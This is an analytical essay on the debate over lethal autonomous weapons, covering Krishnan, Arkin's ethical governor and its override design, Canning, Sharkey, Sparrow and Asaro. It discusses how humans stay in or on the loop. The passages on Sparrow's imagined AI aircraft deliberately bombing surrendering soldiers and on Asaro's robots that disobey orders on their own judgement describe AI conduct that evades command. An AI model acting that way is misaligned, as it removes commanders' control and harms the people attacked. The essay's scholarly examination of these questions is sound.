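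If the work is so unpleasant, an army has a reason to let a reliable machine choose the targets. Krishnan objects that this would relieve the distress by removing the person's involvement in the killing. He calls autonomous weapons "devices rather than tools". When a soldier uses a tool, what it does is his act, but he only puts a device in place, and it then does what it is supposed to do, "if we are lucky". Soldiers become "managers of violence" who find it difficult to hold anyone morally responsible for the deaths. Krishnan expects that they would feel less guilt and that more people might die as a result, including people whom an army may lawfully kill.

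Even if the robots worked perfectly and attacked only combatants, Krishnan thinks the result could look like a massacre and be hard to justify, "even if the target somehow deserved it". In his worst case, people have a place in war only as "targets and victims and not as fighters and deciders". In his best, robots limit the violence and fewer people suffer.

This argument combines two objections that apply to different weapons. The objection to riskless killing applies equally to a Predator and to a cruise missile fired from a ship, so if it is decisive, having a human in the loop does not help. The objection about responsibility applies only when nobody decides on the particular attack, whether or not the soldier who set up the device is under fire. Only the second objection gives a reason to treat autonomous weapons differently from tele-operated ones.

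The psychological evidence is also uncertain. Dabringer mentions recent US Air Force reports that the strain on drone crews might be much smaller than people generally assumed. In a passage of the book that Human Rights Watch quotes, Krishnan asserts that the inhibition against killing is so strong that "most people would rather die than kill somebody". But armies put much effort into training that inhibition out of recruits, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, and many people have been willing to shoot in wars. Krishnan's argument needs only the weaker claim that some soldiers sometimes hesitate or refuse, which a robot would not do unless someone had programmed it to. For this reason he wanted aircraft with nuclear weapons to keep their crews.

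Krishnan is more optimistic about legal responsibility. He proposes that the manufacturer specify a weapon's exact limitations and that the armed forces write rules for its use. After a wrongful killing, a court could check whether the commander had followed the rules and whether the machine had worked as guaranteed. This would establish blame if the commander was careless or the product was defective. But if the commander followed the rules, the machine met its specification and civilians died anyway, neither the commander nor the manufacturer would be at fault, and the responsibility gap would remain. Krishnan replies that a government would be grossly negligent to deploy a weapon that was not sufficiently predictable. That moves the blame to the government, but few governments prosecute themselves.

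### The limits he wanted

Krishnan would start by restricting firepower, since a machine with smaller weapons does less damage when it malfunctions or picks the wrong target. Singer had proposed that robots use only non-lethal weapons on their own authority. Krishnan sees the attraction, because no soldier dies if a robot's non-lethal weapon fails to stop an attacker. But the robot would then be allowed to target people in general. Computers struggled to recognise a human shape, let alone a human who was armed and dangerous, so the robot would hit many innocent people. The weapon's effects would have to be very mild to make that acceptable, and he notes concerns about the long-term health effects of the Active Denial System, an American weapon that heats the skin with a beam.

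He is equally doubtful about the practical value of US Navy engineer John Canning's idea of letting machines attack only military equipment. This would avoid the legal problem against an enemy with tanks and fighter jets, but the enemies in Iraq and Afghanistan used civilian trucks and cars, and even horses. Destroying vehicles also takes more firepower than shooting individuals, which puts bystanders at greater risk. Krishnan concludes that it does not seem right to use autonomous weapons, even non-lethal ones, among civilians.

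Krishnan therefore considers it most important that autonomous weapons be purely defensive and operate only where they are unlikely to harm civilians, for example guarding a closed-off area. After that, he wants to keep the technology from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. He also wants limits on how autonomous machines may become, including measures against superintelligent computers in control of weapons and against "doomsday systems" that retaliate automatically.

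Krishnan gives a reason to doubt that the defensive limit would last. He expects sentry robots such as South Korea's to build up a track record, and he says that if it is good, armies and police forces will be tempted to use them for attack or inside cities. Their success in defense would then be the best argument for lifting the limit. Still, the limit has practical merit because a gun fixed to a border tower cannot advance into a town, and other states can see where it is.

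### Nuclear weapons and the trouble with a ban

Krishnan does not believe a complete ban on autonomous weapons could work, because the states able to build them have too much to gain. He compares them with nuclear weapons, which many scientists and philosophers wanted to abolish in the 1940s and 1950s. The nuclear powers refused, the world came close to nuclear war several times, and states eventually learned to live with the weapons. He hopes for a similar outcome with robots, though he calls this speculation. The most advanced states might keep them to deter one another while a taboo develops against using them, at least in internal wars where the stakes are lower.

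A taboo of that kind would be harder to sustain than the nuclear one. Everyone would know if a state had used a nuclear bomb, but the wreckage of a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Krishnan has already said he does not know how to establish afterwards which of them did.

Krishnan's case against a ban rests on the same difficulty. Suppose a treaty allowed the Predator but prohibited weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A software upgrade could in theory turn a Predator into a prohibited weapon with no visible change. Inspectors would have to read the source code, which no government was likely to show them. Krishnan points to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972, which did not provide for on-site inspections and was violated on a massive scale by the Soviet Union.

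Krishnan proposed a treaty that would cap the number of military robots of a given size, whether tele-operated or autonomous, because inspectors can count aircraft without knowing how their software works. States could also negotiate separate treaties for aircraft, ground vehicles and so on, but he thought that would take even longer. The proposal is sensible, but it wouldn't keep humans in the loop, since a state at its limit could make every drone autonomous and still comply. States would also struggle to agree on a definition of "military robot". If it included cruise missiles, many would refuse to give up what they already had, and if it were narrow, they would design weapons to fall just outside it.

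Krishnan has shown that a ban would be hard to verify, but not that it would be useless. His own example of anti-personnel mines weakens his case. These automatic weapons are cheap and easy to hide, yet most states, though not the United States, Russia or China, had agreed to ban them. A partial ban like this still reduces the number of weapons and makes using them embarrassing.

Krishnan argues in the book for acting early, which is hard to reconcile with his pessimism. Human Rights Watch quotes his warning that once autonomous weapons are in wide use, and prove far superior to others, it becomes "a matter of military necessity to use them". He feared that armies would use this argument to justify the complete automation of war, and wrote that it might be necessary to restrict the weapons, "or maybe even prohibit" them, from the beginning. The legal argument is doubtful, because military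 necessity does not excuse a breach of the other laws of war, but it is plausible that competing armies would act this way. That implies a ban would be easiest before anyone depends on the weapons.

### An uncertain author and a signature

On the publisher's page for *Killer Robots*, a reviewer for *Choice*, a magazine for academic libraries, highly recommends the book, and a reviewer for the *Australian Defence Force Journal* calls it a useful starting point for other researchers. Kanwar (2011), in *Post-Human Humanitarian Law*, reviewed it together with the books by Singer and Arkin and a legal treatise by William Boothby. Kanwar argued in the abstract that the concern for the laws of war was the gradual removal of humans, not the arrival of robots. Wallach and Allen (2010) had posted that abstract the year before in *Autonomy and Accountability in Robot Wars*.

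Another reviewer thought the core of the book was Krishnan's own uncertainty, since he describes astonishingly effective robots that might save lives or bring peace and then warns that they could destroy life on earth. The description is fair, but Krishnan was reasonably definite about what to permit. He would accept defensive machines away from civilians and restrict nearly everything else.

It is therefore surprising that in September 2010 Krishnan signed the Berlin Statement, whose supporters held that machines must not decide to use force and wanted to prohibit armed autonomous robots. He may have thought a ban worth demanding even if he did not expect states to obey it, and the passage about prohibition "from the beginning" shows that he had considered one. But the statement's principle would also rule out the sentry guns he was willing to allow, because they decide to use force.

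He returned to the subject in May 2013 with *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, an article for the website E-International Relations. The article does not mention the statement, and it makes his signature harder to explain because he wrote that "of course" autonomous weapons could comply with ethical standards in war. He now thought the danger lay mainly in the people who would command them. A government facing defeat might remove a robot's ethical safeguards, and a criminal one could use robots for genocide, which human soldiers would normally hesitate to carry out. He recommended international limits, especially on offensive weapons and police use, which is close to what he had said in the interview. He probably shared the Berlin group's wish for a treaty but not its principle that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself.

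In the article, Krishnan also expected advanced armed forces to prefer offensive weapons that pursue one pre-programmed target, such as a tiny drone that finds a particular person by face recognition or DNA and kills only that person. Such an attack is hard to describe in terms of the loop, because a human chooses the victim but the drone identifies the victim and fires without anyone's approval. In the interview, Krishnan had called assassination by such microrobots an extremely worrying prospect.

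His fear that a desperate government would remove the safeguards is a stronger argument for prohibition than he allowed in 2013, because limits on use are weakest when a state is losing. In a later book chapter, *Enforced Transparency*, he came closer to that conclusion. He argued that weapons based on deep learning might be unpredictable and uncontrollable, and that governments should aim to ban the offensive ones. He again used the Biological Weapons Convention as a model, this time for its lessons, and wanted international transparency about how states develop AI.

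## Arkin's Governing Lethal Behavior: at what level is the human in the loop?

Krishnan asked how anyone could establish, after an attack, that a human had been in the loop. Ronald Arkin thought the phrase itself was unclear because it does not say which decision the human makes. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he noted the informal assurances that a person would always be in the loop when a machine used lethal force, and replied that the real question was "at what level is the human in the loop".

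### From a single shot to a whole mission

Arkin's range runs from a person confirming every engagement before the weapon fires to a commander giving an order such as "Take that position using whatever force is necessary", which the machine carries out on its own. Arkin pointed out that armed forces already used weapons with much less human supervision than confirmation of every engagement. His examples were the Phalanx gun, the CAPTOR sea mine, which fires a torpedo at enemy submarines by itself, Patriot air-defence batteries, cruise missiles and "fire and forget" missiles. In all these cases a human is in charge of the weapon and responsible for it, but does not directly supervise the shot.

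In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin wrote that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because a commander gives the robot its mission, as he would a soldier. By this standard nearly every weapon has a human in the loop, including the unwatched perimeter gun, because an officer had switched it on. Arkin's question about the level is a good one to put to officials who promise a human in the loop, but his answer makes that promise very easy to keep. The commander is outside the loop if it covers a single use of force.

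Still, the comparison with soldiers is a serious argument. An officer who orders a platoon to take a hill doesn't approve each shot, and few people object. The officer relies on the soldiers to know the rules and refuse unlawful orders. Arkin wanted to find out whether software could do the same.

### Soldiers as the standard

The US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's work. In an interview for the volume Dabringer edited, Arkin said that the tipping point had been a battlefield video he saw at a Defense Department workshop. It was probably the footage known as "Apache Rules the Night", which his laboratory later turned into a test case. In it, an American helicopter fires on three insurgents who are planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Someone then instructs the pilot to kill the wounded man.

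Arkin's hypothesis was that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He did not expect them to be perfect. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from the book, gives six reasons:

- As Singer also argued, a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It may carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that sees through walls.
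- Its designers can leave out fear and anger.
- It need not share the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing beliefs. Arkin counts this "scenario fulfillment" among the likely causes of the *Vincennes* disaster.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- A robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes it observed, which might discourage them.

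Several of these reasons support replacing soldiers with robots, but not making those robots autonomous rather than tele-operated. A tele-operated machine also has no life to protect, and it can carry the same radar and record the same crimes. Only the points about emotion, stress and speed count against letting a person decide, and an operator in Nevada is already spared much of the fear. Arkin answers that distance is also dangerous because it can lead to "numbed killing", in which operators lose the sense that the people they kill are real.

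His main evidence about soldiers was a report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, dated November 2006, on the mental health and battlefield ethics of American troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions the two services differed:

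| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, which supports Arkin's point about emotion. But the figures mostly concern attitudes and lesser abuses. None of the findings Arkin reproduces gives the rate at which troops shot people they should have spared, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on.

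Arkin also counts it as a human failing that most soldiers in the Second World War did not shoot. In one set of 400 interviews, only 15% of the men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Sharkey cites the same research, by the Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, and notes that critics have attacked its methods. Whatever the true percentage, reluctance to kill is an odd failing to list in an argument about ethics. A robot would lack this reluctance, which Krishnan valued, unless someone programmed a substitute.

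### What the ethical governor checks

Arkin's substitute was the ethical governor, which he named after the device James Watt designed in 1788 to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapons that would carry it out, and it holds two sets of rules. Prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and apply on every mission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission and specify what the robot must attack.

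The governor works through a proposed attack in this order:

1. The robot's sensors and software assign the target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ, which someone sets before the mission, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. The governor turns the available information into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone".
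3. It tests the prohibitions. A single one that applies blocks the attack.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot also holds its fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for a shot that would cause an acceptable amount of damage.

The robot fires only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation does, and the search in step 5 succeeds. Step 4 is stricter than the law because it bars the robot from shooting an enemy combatant whom its orders do not mention, which a soldier may lawfully do. Arkin wanted every lethal act to follow from an instruction that some identifiable person had written and another had accepted.

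Step 5 has to express proportionality in numbers. In the prototype, each target has a military necessity from 1 to 5. The program accepts no collateral damage at 1, a low level at 2, a medium level at 3 and 4, and a high level at 5. The team made up these values for the demonstration. In a real system, human judgement would still enter the decision, but perhaps months before the attack, when someone filled in the table. That person would decide how much civilian harm the destruction of a convoy could justify without knowing which convoy or which civilians would be involved.

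### A funeral in the kill zone

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) takes one of its scenarios from a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs patrols two kill zones. In the first, it finds enemy fighters assembled in a cemetery. The control software proposes an attack because the team had set it to attack any enemy it identified.

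The governor now has four true statements: the target is identified, it is inside the kill zone, it is an assembly of fighters, and it is near a cultural landmark. One rule prohibits an attack if the target is identified and is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the attack. The drone continues its mission, and the system reports which rule blocked the attack. The mission also obliges the drone to attack assemblies of fighters, but this makes no difference because the program tests prohibitions first.

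The program reached the same decision as the American officers had in 2006. This shows that software can apply a rule consistently, but not that it would do better than the officers. The simulation also gave the program the hardest part of the answer, that the people in the cemetery were fighters and not the dead man's family. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate discrimination between targets was a major assumption of the research.

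The prohibition in Arkin's scenario also covers only the cemetery, so it would not protect mourners on their way there. Sharkey mentions reports of troops who let insurgents pass with a coffin and took off their helmets as a mark of respect. A drone that met the same procession on the road would go on to check whether it had an obligation to attack. A programmer could add a rule about coffins, but Sharkey worries that there may be no end to such exceptions and that nobody can list them beforehand.

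In another scenario, an enemy convoy is between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The program finds a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, though it may kill whoever is in the taxi. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it finds no acceptable position. In the team's invented figures, the bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and the Hellfire missile 20%. The bomb endangers noncombatants within 2,000 feet, the missile only within 20. Because the bomb is acceptable, the program never checks whether the missile might spare the taxi. A commander could compare the two weapons, though he might still choose the bomb.

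### Who can override the governor

In Arkin's design, the human is involved mostly before launch. An operator logs in with a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and picks a mission that a superior has already authorised. The software presents the obligations one at a time, with related cases from the news, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator has to accept each of them, then type his or her name to take responsibility. The team checked, with an experimenter playing a novice, that the software displayed all the rules, but did not yet know whether it made operators more likely to obey the laws of war.

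During the mission, an override reverses the governor's decision. One operator can withdraw permission to fire immediately, without going through an explanation first. Allowing the system to fire when the governor has refused permission requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. They must acknowledge each rule they are about to break, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system could only err on the side of not firing.

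This asymmetry is sensible because it makes restraint easy and extra violence difficult. But the system could still wrongly fire. If it misidentifies a farmer as a fighter from its camera images, the governor will approve the attack because it breaks no rule, and only an operator who is watching and has time to react can prevent it. Arkin's definition of an autonomous robot requires human involvement only in assigning the mission. The design therefore allows for a human on the loop but does not require one, even if an operator accepted the rules beforehand.

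### Canning's bow and archer

John Canning, the US Navy engineer whose proposal Krishnan thought impractical, objected that software as complex as Arkin's governor would almost certainly contain errors when it reached the field, and that nobody could know when the last one had been fixed. He also thought the robot unlikely to pass a legal review, because it would target people.

Canning's own proposal, to let machines target other machines and let men target men, grew out of talks with government lawyers. Canning (2009), in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, describes a meeting at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, on 23 September 2003 about what it would take to produce armed robots that could decide for themselves when to fire. The Navy's lawyers were going to require a man in the loop for any such weapon designed to target people, but they saw a possibility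 of autonomous use if it targeted only the "bow" or the "arrow", and not the human "archer".

He found that the Navy and Army already had weapons that fitted it, including Aegis in its Automatic Special mode, CAPTOR and Patriot. Like Krishnan, he cited mines as a precedent. His "dream machine" would walk up to an enemy soldier, saw his rifle in half, hand back the pieces and wish him a nice day. Against a tank, a robot might put a hole through the gun barrel and leave the crew alive.

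Unlike Arkin, Canning clearly specifies the level of human control by requiring a human to approve any attack aimed at a person. His rule has the same weakness as the Pentagon safety group's proposal, because a machine that aims at a tank or a submarine may kill the crew. Canning accepted this because the crew are lawful targets anyway. But the people inside a target may also be on one's own side, as they were when Patriot destroyed two allied aircraft in 2003.

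Sharkey thought the proposal belonged to "mythical artificial intelligence". He argued that in most circumstances a robot could not pinpoint a weapon without pinpointing the person holding it, or even tell weapons from other objects. He imagined a little girl offering a robot her ice cream and the robot killing her because it mistook the cone for a gun. An enemy could also trick a robot into attacking a school by putting weapons on its roof. This is the more lasting objection, because the trick would work even if the robot recognised every weapon correctly.

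### Whether a program can recognise a civilian

Sharkey's main reply to Arkin was that ethical rules are useless if the robot cannot identify the people they protect. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer needs a precise definition of a civilian. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the matter to common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines only who is not a civilian. Even with a good definition, the robot would have to get the relevant facts from its cameras, lasers and heat sensors. Sharkey thought these could detect that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else.

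The point about definitions was stronger in 2009 than it is now, because engineers no longer have to define a cat to build software that recognises one. The software can learn from labelled pictures. But reliable labels for combatants would be scarce. Whether someone is a combatant can depend on membership of an armed group or on intentions, and a picture may show neither. Sharkey's examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Even afterwards, people often cannot agree who was a civilian, as the disputed casualty figures for drone strikes in Pakistan show.

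Arkin kept software that learns from examples out of the governor's ethical components so that people could inspect and correct the rules. Using such software to classify targets would also weaken this advantage. People could still read the rules, but perhaps nobody could say why the robot classified a particular man as a combatant.

Surrender raises the same problem. The governor has a rule that friendly forces should take surrendering enemies prisoner. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby, Arkin and colleagues, recounts that Iraqi soldiers in 1991 waved makeshift white flags at an unarmed American drone that was observing the effects of a battleship's shelling. A person watching the video could understand what they meant. An autonomous drone would have to recognise the flags before it could apply the rule.

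Arkin could reply, like Krishnan, that the machine only has to make fewer mistakes than people do. Sharkey himself describes how CIA drone operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people with a missile. Later reports described the dead as local men collecting scrap metal. Arkin also wanted his robots kept out of counterinsurgency and away from large civilian populations. He would use them only in open, declared war, after a warning to civilians, for narrow tasks such as countering snipers. These limits exclude many of Sharkey's examples, but also the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, from which Arkin's laboratory took both the funeral and the helicopter video.

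Sharkey doubted that armed forces would respect such limits, and an army could easily keep the robot and drop the conditions. He feared that officials would use the promise of a robot with a conscience to quiet political opposition, and would tell the public that engineers would eventually solve the discrimination problem. Commanders might also blame the software for civilian deaths. Neither danger is Arkin's fault, and any research on making a weapon safer carries the same risks. Sharkey wanted international limits on such weapons and would have preferred to spend the money on ethical training and closer monitoring of troops. He conceded that if armed autonomous robots were inevitable, work like Arkin's would be needed.

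### A pint of beer

Arkin and Sharkey bet a pint of beer on whether machines able to discriminate between combatants and civilians would be in operation within 25 years. Arkin believed they would, and Sharkey thought this much too optimistic. Sharkey mentioned the bet in his interview for Dabringer's volume, when he was still planning the committee that became ICRAC in September 2009, so it should run until about 2034.

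Arkin's bet has roughly eight years left at the end of 2026. Heller (2023) writes that armed forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous mode offensively in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Russia's Lancet drone circles a set area and then attacks a preselected target without human intervention. This doesn't win Arkin the bet, because a drone only has to find a target that a person has already selected, and using a weapon doesn't show that it can tell a fighter from a civilian. It does bear out Sharkey's fear that states would use such weapons before knowing whether they could make that distinction.

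Technical progress has helped Arkin's case in one respect, because software in 2026 can describe an ordinary photograph in detail and would seldom confuse an ice cream with a gun. But recognising that a man has a rifle still does not show whether he is an insurgent, a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep.

Sharkey's account of the bet does not specify a test, and the result may depend on which one they choose. A machine that can pick out uniformed soldiers in open country would meet Arkin's conditions for use but would not resolve Sharkey's objections, which mostly concern insurgents among civilians. A fair test would show machines and trained soldiers the same footage of people whose status investigators had established independently, and count separately how often each mistook a civilian for a combatant. In 2017 Arkin thought that ethical autonomy was probably still "a decade or two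 away" from use on the battlefield, which means some time between 2027 and 2037, and the last three years of that range would be too late for him to win the bet.

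## The founders of ICRAC: machines should not decide to kill

The committee Sharkey was planning when he described his bet with Arkin began with four members, who had different reasons for wanting it. Sharkey thought that robots could not tell civilians from combatants and that the American armed forces meant to use them anyway. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, feared that autonomous weapons would kill people and leave nobody a court could fairly blame. Peter Asaro, a philosopher then at Rutgers University in New Jersey, worked on just war theory, the study of when a war is justified and how soldiers may fight it. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, worried mainly about arms races and accidental war. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled that the four had "different as well as shared concerns".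 In September 2009 the four agreed that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people.

### From the runway to the target

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey wrote that plans to automate killing had featured in most American military roadmaps since 2004. He described a "staged move" in which people would first supervise attacks instead of approving each one, and later would not be needed at all. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), he described the same progression by task. Software would first take over flight, including take-off, navigation and avoiding obstacles. Then it would select targets, and eventually robots would find and kill targets without human intervention. Officials would still say that a person was somewhere in the loop, but that person would only send in a swarm and perhaps call it off, if there was still radio or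 satellite contact.

"In, On, or Out of the Loop", a section of Sharkey's chapter, begins with cost. Tele-operated machines, he writes, are more expensive to make and need many support staff. Like Singer, he sees that robots cannot be "force multipliers" if a soldier has to steer each one, and he concludes that the military's plans require autonomy. Aircraft flying in swarms under a single pilot would also have to make their own decisions, he writes, even on lethal missions, because a human would be too slow.

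As with Singer's ten ground robots, this argument supports automating the steering more than the firing, unless requests to fire came faster than anyone could consider them. Sharkey's case for the last stage therefore depends on speed, for which he relied on the Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009), its civilian head and its chief of staff approved the plan on 23 June 2009. Sharkey quotes the plan's forecast that humans will no longer be "in the loop" but "on the loop", monitoring certain decisions, while advances in AI let the systems make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input".

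Sharkey's chapter makes the US Air Force sound more decided than it was, because he leaves out some of the context. The Air Force wrote in its plan that humans would "increasingly" be on the loop, and gave 2047 as the date by which machines might observe, decide and act within micro- or nanoseconds. Sharkey omits the date. The plan's next paragraph allows machines to make lethal decisions only if political and military leaders first resolve the legal and ethical questions, including whether machines should have this ability at all. Commanders would set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and the people monitoring an operation could override the system instantly.

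Sharkey knew about the condition. Palmer (2009), in the BBC News report *Call for debate on killer robots*, says he told a London meeting that American forces had for the first time mentioned resolving such ethical concerns in their plans. He may have thought the condition would not delay anything for long, and the plan does describe a path to "full autonomy". *Path to Autonomy* (Moral Machines, 2009), a post on the blog of Wallach and Allen's book, drew the uncomfortable conclusion that the Air Force saw the remaining barriers as legal and ethical rather than technological.

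His other evidence in that section is weaker. He cites advice that the US Navy should gain experience with autonomous vehicles, an autonomous ground vehicle called the Crusher, and a trial in which several drones completed a series of tasks together. None of these, as he presents them, involves a machine choosing whom to kill. FindLaw's *When Machines Kill* provides better evidence. It quotes an Air Force strategy paper that listed "automatic target engagement" among the technologies that would revolutionise the human role in air warfare. But that 2009 paper was a long-range plan, not a commitment. It was meant to look ahead to 2047, and the Air Force replaced it with the *RPA Vector* (2014) less than five years later.

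Singer had described humans leaving the loop through a series of exceptions, none of them intended to remove the human. In Sharkey's account, officials had planned the removal in writing. That gives campaigners more to work with, because they can ask those officials to change the plan. The two accounts still overlap, because the Air Force expected to build the trust needed for autonomy "incrementally", which is roughly how Singer thought the change would happen without a plan.

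Sharkey also saw that a new autonomous weapon might be introduced without a new legal decision. When the Air Force put Hellfire missiles on the Predator, its lawyers reasoned that both had already passed review, so the combination did not need to. An army could make the same argument for mounting an approved gun on an approved robot. Or it could compare the robot to the BLU-108, a submunition that releases four warheads that each search for hot objects such as vehicles. The BLU-108 would destroy buses as readily as tanks, but only within 820 feet, whereas a mobile robot could go as far as its fuel or battery allowed.

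Some soldiers shared the founders' principle. Sharkey quotes Colonel Lee Fetterman, who worked on Future Combat Systems and thought highly of the PackBot he had used to search caves in Afghanistan. "Men should decide to kill other men, not machines," Fetterman said. His objection would apply even if a robot could recognise every civilian, whereas Sharkey's main objection, which he had debated with Arkin, would no longer hold if the machines improved enough.

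### Whom to try for a war crime

Sparrow's argument doesn't depend on robots making mistakes either. In *Killer Robots* (2007), an article that shares its title with Krishnan's later book, he imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

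Sparrow assumes that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Courts also can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify the people responsible. Sparrow allows that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically do so, and suggests that this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

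The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle becomes responsible. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

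Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a bombardment knows that some shells will land off target, and is held responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons such as cruise missiles. He thinks it stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does but do not determine it.

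The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could fine it, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow says that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. People would also have to care about that suffering enough to feel they had seriously wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. No existing weapon was close to meeting this standard. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending robots instead of soldiers would no longer avoid such losses.

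Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future. Because of this responsibility gap, using them would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody answers for the deaths, or to the officer punished for something he could not control.

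The best reply is that an officer can accept a risk without controlling the outcome, just as he doesn't control where each shell lands. If he knows that a robot attacks surrendering soldiers once in a thousand missions and sends it anyway, a court can judge that choice. Sparrow answers that this treats a supposedly smart weapon as an unreliable dumb one, which is hard to reconcile with the claims people make for it. But those claims don't change what the officer knew. Sparrow's argument is stronger when the robot does something nobody had foreseen as a risk, because the officer cannot have knowingly accepted it.

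In *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, his interview for Dabringer's volume, Sparrow moved some way towards the reply. He expected armed forces to make commanders strictly liable, meaning liable even when not at fault, and thought the forces would have to do so if they used weapons with something like genuine artificial intelligence. He still worried that this was unfair, because a commander who has done everything feasible to control his troops can blame those who disobey him, but can't blame a machine. He thought it would be fairer if the commander were free to refuse the robot, and that otherwise whoever ordered him to use it should be liable.

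The responsibility gap arises only when people would want to say that the robot itself made the decision, and Sparrow said in the interview that no military robot of the time was anywhere near this. If a person fires a weapon by remote control, that person is responsible. If a robot merely reacts to its surroundings, however sophisticated its computer, Sparrow compared it to a landmine, for which the people who laid, ordered or designed it are responsible. So the responsibility gap gives no reason to prohibit the sentry guns and armed drones that states were likely to build next.

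Sparrow wanted to limit robotic weapons for other reasons. He feared that they would make governments readier to start wars, and that fully autonomous ones would give machines "a trigger for war". He did not think that robots would cause unnecessary suffering or necessarily kill more people than the weapons they replaced. But he pointed out that there could be good reasons not to develop a weapon even if it would be ethical to use once it existed. He later conceded in *Robots and respect* that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted domains, was stronger than critics had acknowledged, although he still thought there was something ethically wrong with it.

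### Robots that disobey

In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) traced his interest to a dissertation on the history of cybernetic models of the brain and to his review of a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. His paper *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* applied the theory of Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* was for many years a standard text at the US military academy at West Point. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro* describes one of his scenarios, in which robots take over a country in a sort of revolution or civil war. Asaro asks whether another state would have a just cause to intervene.

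The scenario is remote, but it shows a difficulty with a theory written for human fighters. Someone has to decide what the robots are before anyone can apply it. If the robots are a party to a civil war, outsiders may have a duty to stay out of it, but if they are malfunctioning equipment, sending help looks more like disaster relief.

Engadget's *Philosopher ponders the implications of robot warfare* (2009) reported on an interview in which Asaro discussed giving military machines some form of moral agency and programming them to disobey certain orders. Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, and an army of perfectly obedient robots would lack that safeguard. Arkin's governor is a limited substitute because it can block an attack that breaks a coded rule. A robot that refused orders on its own judgement would be a better safeguard against a criminal commander, but it would also give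 a decent commander less control and make Sparrow's problem worse.

Asaro concluded that under Walzer's theory, robot soldiers were neither "completely morally acceptable nor completely morally unacceptable", a much milder position than the principle he signed in September 2009. The two positions are compatible if existing rules leave the matter open and states therefore need a new one. That would be a reason to seek a treaty rather than to argue that the weapons are already illegal.

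### Armed drones and the treaties

Altmann said in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* that he had done physics research for disarmament for 25 years, including work on sensors for checking whether states keep their agreements. He practised what he called preventive arms control, which means assessing a weapon and limiting it before it becomes widespread. His studies of microsystems and nanotechnology had already led him to recommend limits on military robots, including extremely small ones.

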